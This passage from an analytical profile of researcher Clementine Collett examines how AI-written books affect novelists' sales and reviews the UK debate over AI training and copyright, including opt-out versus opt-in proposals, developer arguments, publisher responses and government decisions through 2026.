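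A study of book sales from January 2023 to March 2026, described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, also offers better evidence about competition because it uses the kind of market data that Collett's survey lacked. The cumulative number of books released grew 38-fold, while quarterly sales grew sevenfold. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a cumulative total can only rise. But revenue per book also fell in most genres, and the researchers found that books with substantial AI text accounted for most of the growth in titles.

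Most of these AI books sell very few copies. They made up 20% of the books in the sample but 12% of sales and about 11% of revenue, so the average one earned roughly half as much as the average book without substantial AI text. Some take places near the top of the rankings, and the researchers found that books with no AI text lose the most. This supports what the novelists told Collett about competition, but gives less support to the idea that AI will replace them entirely, since almost 90% of the revenue still went to books without substantial AI text.

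## Copyright proposals, responses and current role, 2025 to 2026

Most of Collett's proposals for protecting novelists concern copyright. A company must copy a novel to train a model on it, and in the UK copying a whole book normally requires the copyright owner's permission. The law makes an exception for text and data mining (using software to find patterns in large amounts of material), but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government began consulting on whether to extend the exception to companies that train AI.

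The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists four options: leave the law as it was, require a licence in all cases, allow commercial data mining, or allow it unless the owner of a work objected. The government preferred the last, known as the opt-out model. Collett argued for an opt-in model, in which a company must get permission, and normally pay, before using a work.

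### Collett's case against the opt-out

Collett set out her objections in January 2025 in *A call to AI action*, an article for The Bookseller. A novelist might put her first chapter on her website and add a notice in the page's code to tell AI companies not to use it. But a company could copy the chapter from a bookseller's site, which she doesn't control, or might have trained its model on it before she added the notice. Some authors wouldn't know that they had to object.

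A month later Collett developed the argument in the *BRAID Researchers’ Response to the UK AI & Copyright Consultation* (Bryan-Kinns, Bunz, Collett and colleagues, 2025). She pointed out that few people use opt-outs, yet 91% of writers in the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society's survey thought companies should ask their permission. An opt-out would therefore treat many authors as willing only because they had done nothing. This is her best argument because it holds even if the technology for opting out works perfectly.

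Another of her arguments is much weaker. She wrote that more data doesn't necessarily make models better, citing a 2021 paper on the dangers of very large models, and that the government should encourage models that need less data. But Collett also wants developers to pay for novels, and they would have little reason to do so if they could manage without them.

Her alternative combined opt-in with stronger copyright law, full disclosure of training data, audits, central enforcement and fair payment, possibly through royalties. She also wanted the government to deal with past infringement and with old contracts in which authors had transferred their rights. Otherwise a publisher might be able to license a novel for AI training under an old contract that its author signed without that use in mind.

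Collett added that AI companies are often more open to regulation than people think, citing her doctoral thesis, *Framing gender bias in the design of AI recruitment technology* (2024), as evidence. A company that sells recruitment software may well welcome rules, because it can show clients that it complies. This applies less obviously to companies that have already trained chatbots on millions of books and might have to pay for them.

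In June 2025 she presented the case at a seminar for policy fellows at Cambridge. According to Buckley, she argued that the UK's strong copyright law and creative sector gave it a chance to set a global precedent. The discussion afterwards covered how complicated fair payment would be and how AI could help people with disabilities.

### What novelists and publishers wanted

In Collett's report on the novel, published that November, 83% of the 332 respondents said that the opt-out model would be bad for publishing and 86% preferred opt-in, according to the University of Cambridge. Of the 258 novelists, 93% said they would probably or definitely opt out. Majorities this large could remain even after correcting for a lot of bias in who chose to answer.

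The opt-in model in the survey included payment, so the 86% figure doesn't separate respondents who cared mainly about consent from those who cared mainly about money. The 93% were stating an intention to opt out. If Collett is right that few people use opt-outs, many of these novelists would never do so, and companies would be free to use their books.

Collective licensing was the novelists' most popular choice for how licensing should work, selected by 48%. A writers' union or society would grant permissions and collect fees for many authors at once. This makes economic sense because one novel is worth almost nothing to a developer that has millions of books, and negotiating with its author could easily cost more than the licence. A society that represents thousands of novelists can offer a collection worth paying for.

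The earlier Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society survey found that about 81% of writers would welcome a collective licence, according to Publishers Weekly. This is compatible with Collett's 48%, since writers can welcome a collective licence without preferring it to the alternatives. But 72% also wanted to keep the right to opt out, so a collective scheme without that right would probably lose much of that support.

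Besides licensing, Collett mainly recommends that AI companies disclose their training data in detail. An author who can't find out whether a company used her book will struggle to sue it or to charge it a fee. AI developers told a House of Lords committee that detailed disclosure would be technically difficult and expensive, and would reveal commercially sensitive information.

She also wants the Department for Education to require AI-free creative writing and reading in schools. In her summary for IFOW, she cites figures showing that one in four children aged 8 to 12 uses AI and that four in ten of those, or about one child in ten overall, use it for creative tasks. Her respondents feared that such children would lose skills, but they were novelists and people who work in publishing, not teachers or pupils. Still, some writing lessons without AI would be an easy precaution, whether or not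 the fear is correct.

### The case for an exception

AI developers and their trade bodies put the opposing case to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which published its report, *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, in 2026. Some compared training a model to human learning. On this view, a developer shouldn't have to pay for what its model has learned, just as a novelist who has read a hundred thrillers doesn't owe their authors a share of her next book. Google and Meta added that no single work makes much difference to a model.

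The committee rejected the comparison, citing the US Copyright Office's point that people remember books imperfectly, while developers make perfect digital copies and build models that can produce competing works at enormous speed. The novelist also usually bought those thrillers or borrowed them from a library. The comparison may explain why she needn't pay again when she writes her own book, but not why a developer should get its copies for nothing. When the committee reported in March 2026, no UK court had yet ruled on whether unlicensed training infringes copyright.

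Developers also said the law was driving investment abroad. Europe Economics, a consultancy, and the CCIA, a technology trade association, estimated that an exception would bring the UK $6.4 billion of AI investment in 2025, compared with $1.9 billion to $3.2 billion without one. But they did not count losses to the creative industries. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre told the committee there was little evidence that copyright was the main reason AI companies based important operations elsewhere.

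Collett went further in *(Still) Waiting for Clear Paths Forward* (Lacy and Collett, 2026), an article with Thomas Lacy, IFOW's policy lead. They call it a myth that copyright law is hindering innovation, and point out that the UK ranks third in the world for AI investment. But that ranking doesn't make the developers' claim a myth, because a country can come third and still lose projects to its rivals. In its impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK Government says it knows of no companies training frontier models, the most advanced kind, in UK data centres. Copyright could be one reason for that, as could expensive electricity, so the developers' claim is unproven.

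Collett and the committee also argue from the size of the creative industries. The committee compared the industries' £124 billion contribution to the economy in 2023 with about £12 billion for AI in 2024. This comparison makes the choice look easier than it is, because the official definition of the creative industries includes software. According to the impact assessment, IT and software accounted for £62 billion of the industries' £146 billion total in 2024, and that £62 billion includes a significant part of the AI sector. Publishing contributes £11 billion a year, according to the University of Cambridge.

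The bigger difficulty for Collett's proposal is that companies train most frontier models abroad, where UK copyright law doesn't apply. An opt-in law that covered only training in the UK would change little for them. The government's licensing option, which Collett wanted ministers to build on, would therefore also require imported models to have complied with UK law. According to the impact assessment, some developers might then delay releasing their models in the UK or leave the market. That would hurt many people outside the copyright dispute, as well as novelists who use AI.

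Nobody knows how likely this is. It would depend on the price of the licences and how much the developers earn in the UK. The opt-out model would have the same problem, since a company training its models in the US could ignore a British author's objection.

### What copyright can't fix

Novelists would still face much of the competition they fear even if every company obeyed an opt-in law. A developer could train a model on licensed and out-of-copyright books, and its customers could still use it to write a romance every week. Copyright protects the words of a particular book, not its style or genre. Novelists also wouldn't regain copywriting clients who now use chatbots, although licence fees might replace some of the lost income.

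The committee recommended new protection against AI outputs "in the style of" a particular creator. For novels, this could easily go too far. Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property lawyer at the University of Sussex, told the committee that extending copyright to style would come close to granting monopolies over artistic techniques. Novelists imitate each other all the time, and a law against AI imitation might be hard to limit to AI.

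Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, has proposed a levy on companies that sell generative AI. A levy would address competition more directly than a licence, because nobody would have to prove which books a company had copied. It could presumably also apply to models trained abroad. But it would not give authors the right to refuse, which many of Collett's respondents wanted.

Collett's collaborators had already looked beyond copyright. In a brief published by the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), Neff, Lacy and others asked the government to study AI's effects on the creative workforce as well as to encourage licensing. Lacy and Collett likewise describe copyright as one of many challenges creative workers face.

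### The publishers' response

Sara Lloyd, Global AI Lead at Pan Macmillan, replied to Collett's report in an open letter to the publisher's authors and illustrators. In *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*, Lloyd supports opt-in and paid licensing and lists the company's lobbying against the government's plan. She writes that 86% of literary creatives "would opt-in, given a licensing-based market".

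The survey didn't show that. The 86% preferred a system in which companies have to ask permission first, and someone could prefer that in order to refuse. The figure doesn't show how many novels would be available to license, or at what price. The mistake makes a licensing market look more promising than the evidence supports.

Lloyd defends Pan Macmillan's own use of AI, which she says helps with marketing, analysing market data and finding new readers. She suggests it could also streamline submissions. She tells authors that the company's interests are "entirely aligned" with theirs. That claim is fair with regard to AI companies that copy books without paying. It is less convincing about costs, since a publisher saves money when it uses AI instead of a translator or an audiobook narrator, neither of whom Lloyd mentions.

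Bluemoose Books, a small literary publisher, has taken the opposite approach. Its founder, Kevin Duffy, told Collett that it would use no AI and would put a stamp on its covers to say so, which would let readers who care choose accordingly.

Such a stamp might reassure readers, but it wouldn't protect novelists from false suspicion. A publisher that promises AI-free books still has to take its authors' word for it. It also has more to lose if an author comes under suspicion, and may be quicker to drop her. The 2026 disputes over suspected AI-written novels don't show how often such accusations are false.

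### From principles to licences

On 7 January 2026 Neff chaired a discussion of these problems among 20 people, including writers, publishers, lawyers, trade unionists and members of Parliament. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (2026), they already largely agreed that authors should control how companies use their work, be paid for that use and be told about it. They wanted to move on to the practical details. One participant asked for sample licences, so that writers could see what they might be signing and suggest changes.

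This was a sensible request, because "fair licensing" is vague until someone specifies the fee, the permitted uses and the author's share. Participants also saw that a licensing market would need better information about training data. One said that AI companies claim they can't specify which data they used, but have done so in court when pressed. If that is right, the obstacle is less technical than the companies suggest.

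The participants also wanted publishers to explain how they use AI, and online booksellers to share data on how many AI-generated books they sell. They called for research on whether the public values such books, a gap Collett had identified in June. Several wanted technology companies to join the discussion, and one pointed out that companies trying to build AI responsibly were not in the government's working groups on copyright.

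### UK policy since the report

The Lords committee published its report on 6 March 2026 and agreed with most of Collett's position. It urged the government to rule out the opt-out model, make licensing the starting point and legally require AI companies to disclose their training data. It also suggested giving authors a right to fair payment that they could not sign away, managed by collective bodies.

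There is little sign that Collett's study caused any of this. The committee's list of witnesses includes the Society of Authors, but not Collett, the MCTD or IFOW. In September 2025, two months before her report came out, ministers were already saying that they no longer had a preferred option.

On 18 March 2026 the government confirmed that the opt-out model was no longer its preferred way forward. Most of the 11,520 responses to its consultation had rejected the model. Many responses repeated template letters, so they are a better measure of how well the creative industries had organised than of public opinion. The government doesn't name Collett in the overview of its report, but says officials read every response, presumably including the one she had helped to write.

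The UK Government did not adopt Collett's alternative either. It said it would not reform copyright until it was confident that a change would help both the economy and the public. It planned to work with the industry to develop best practice on disclosure, and not to intervene in the licensing market for now. According to the law firm Wiggin, it would also launch a working group on whether to help independent and smaller creative organisations license their work.

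In May the government told the Lords committee again that it no longer favoured an opt-out, according to WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). By June it was focusing on enforcing existing copyright law, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* (2026). That law already formally resembles an opt-in system, but the government had not imposed the disclosure duty that Collett thinks authors need to enforce it. The committee had asked for a final decision within 12 months, which would be by March 2027.

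### Current role

Collett's article with Lacy, dated 3 March 2026, describes her as a BRAID research fellow at Cambridge and a research fellow at IFOW. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy had announced that the BRAID fellowship would run for 12 to 18 months from May 2024, so it should have ended by about November 2025. Either it was extended or she kept the title afterwards. She does not appear to have taken a public position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.
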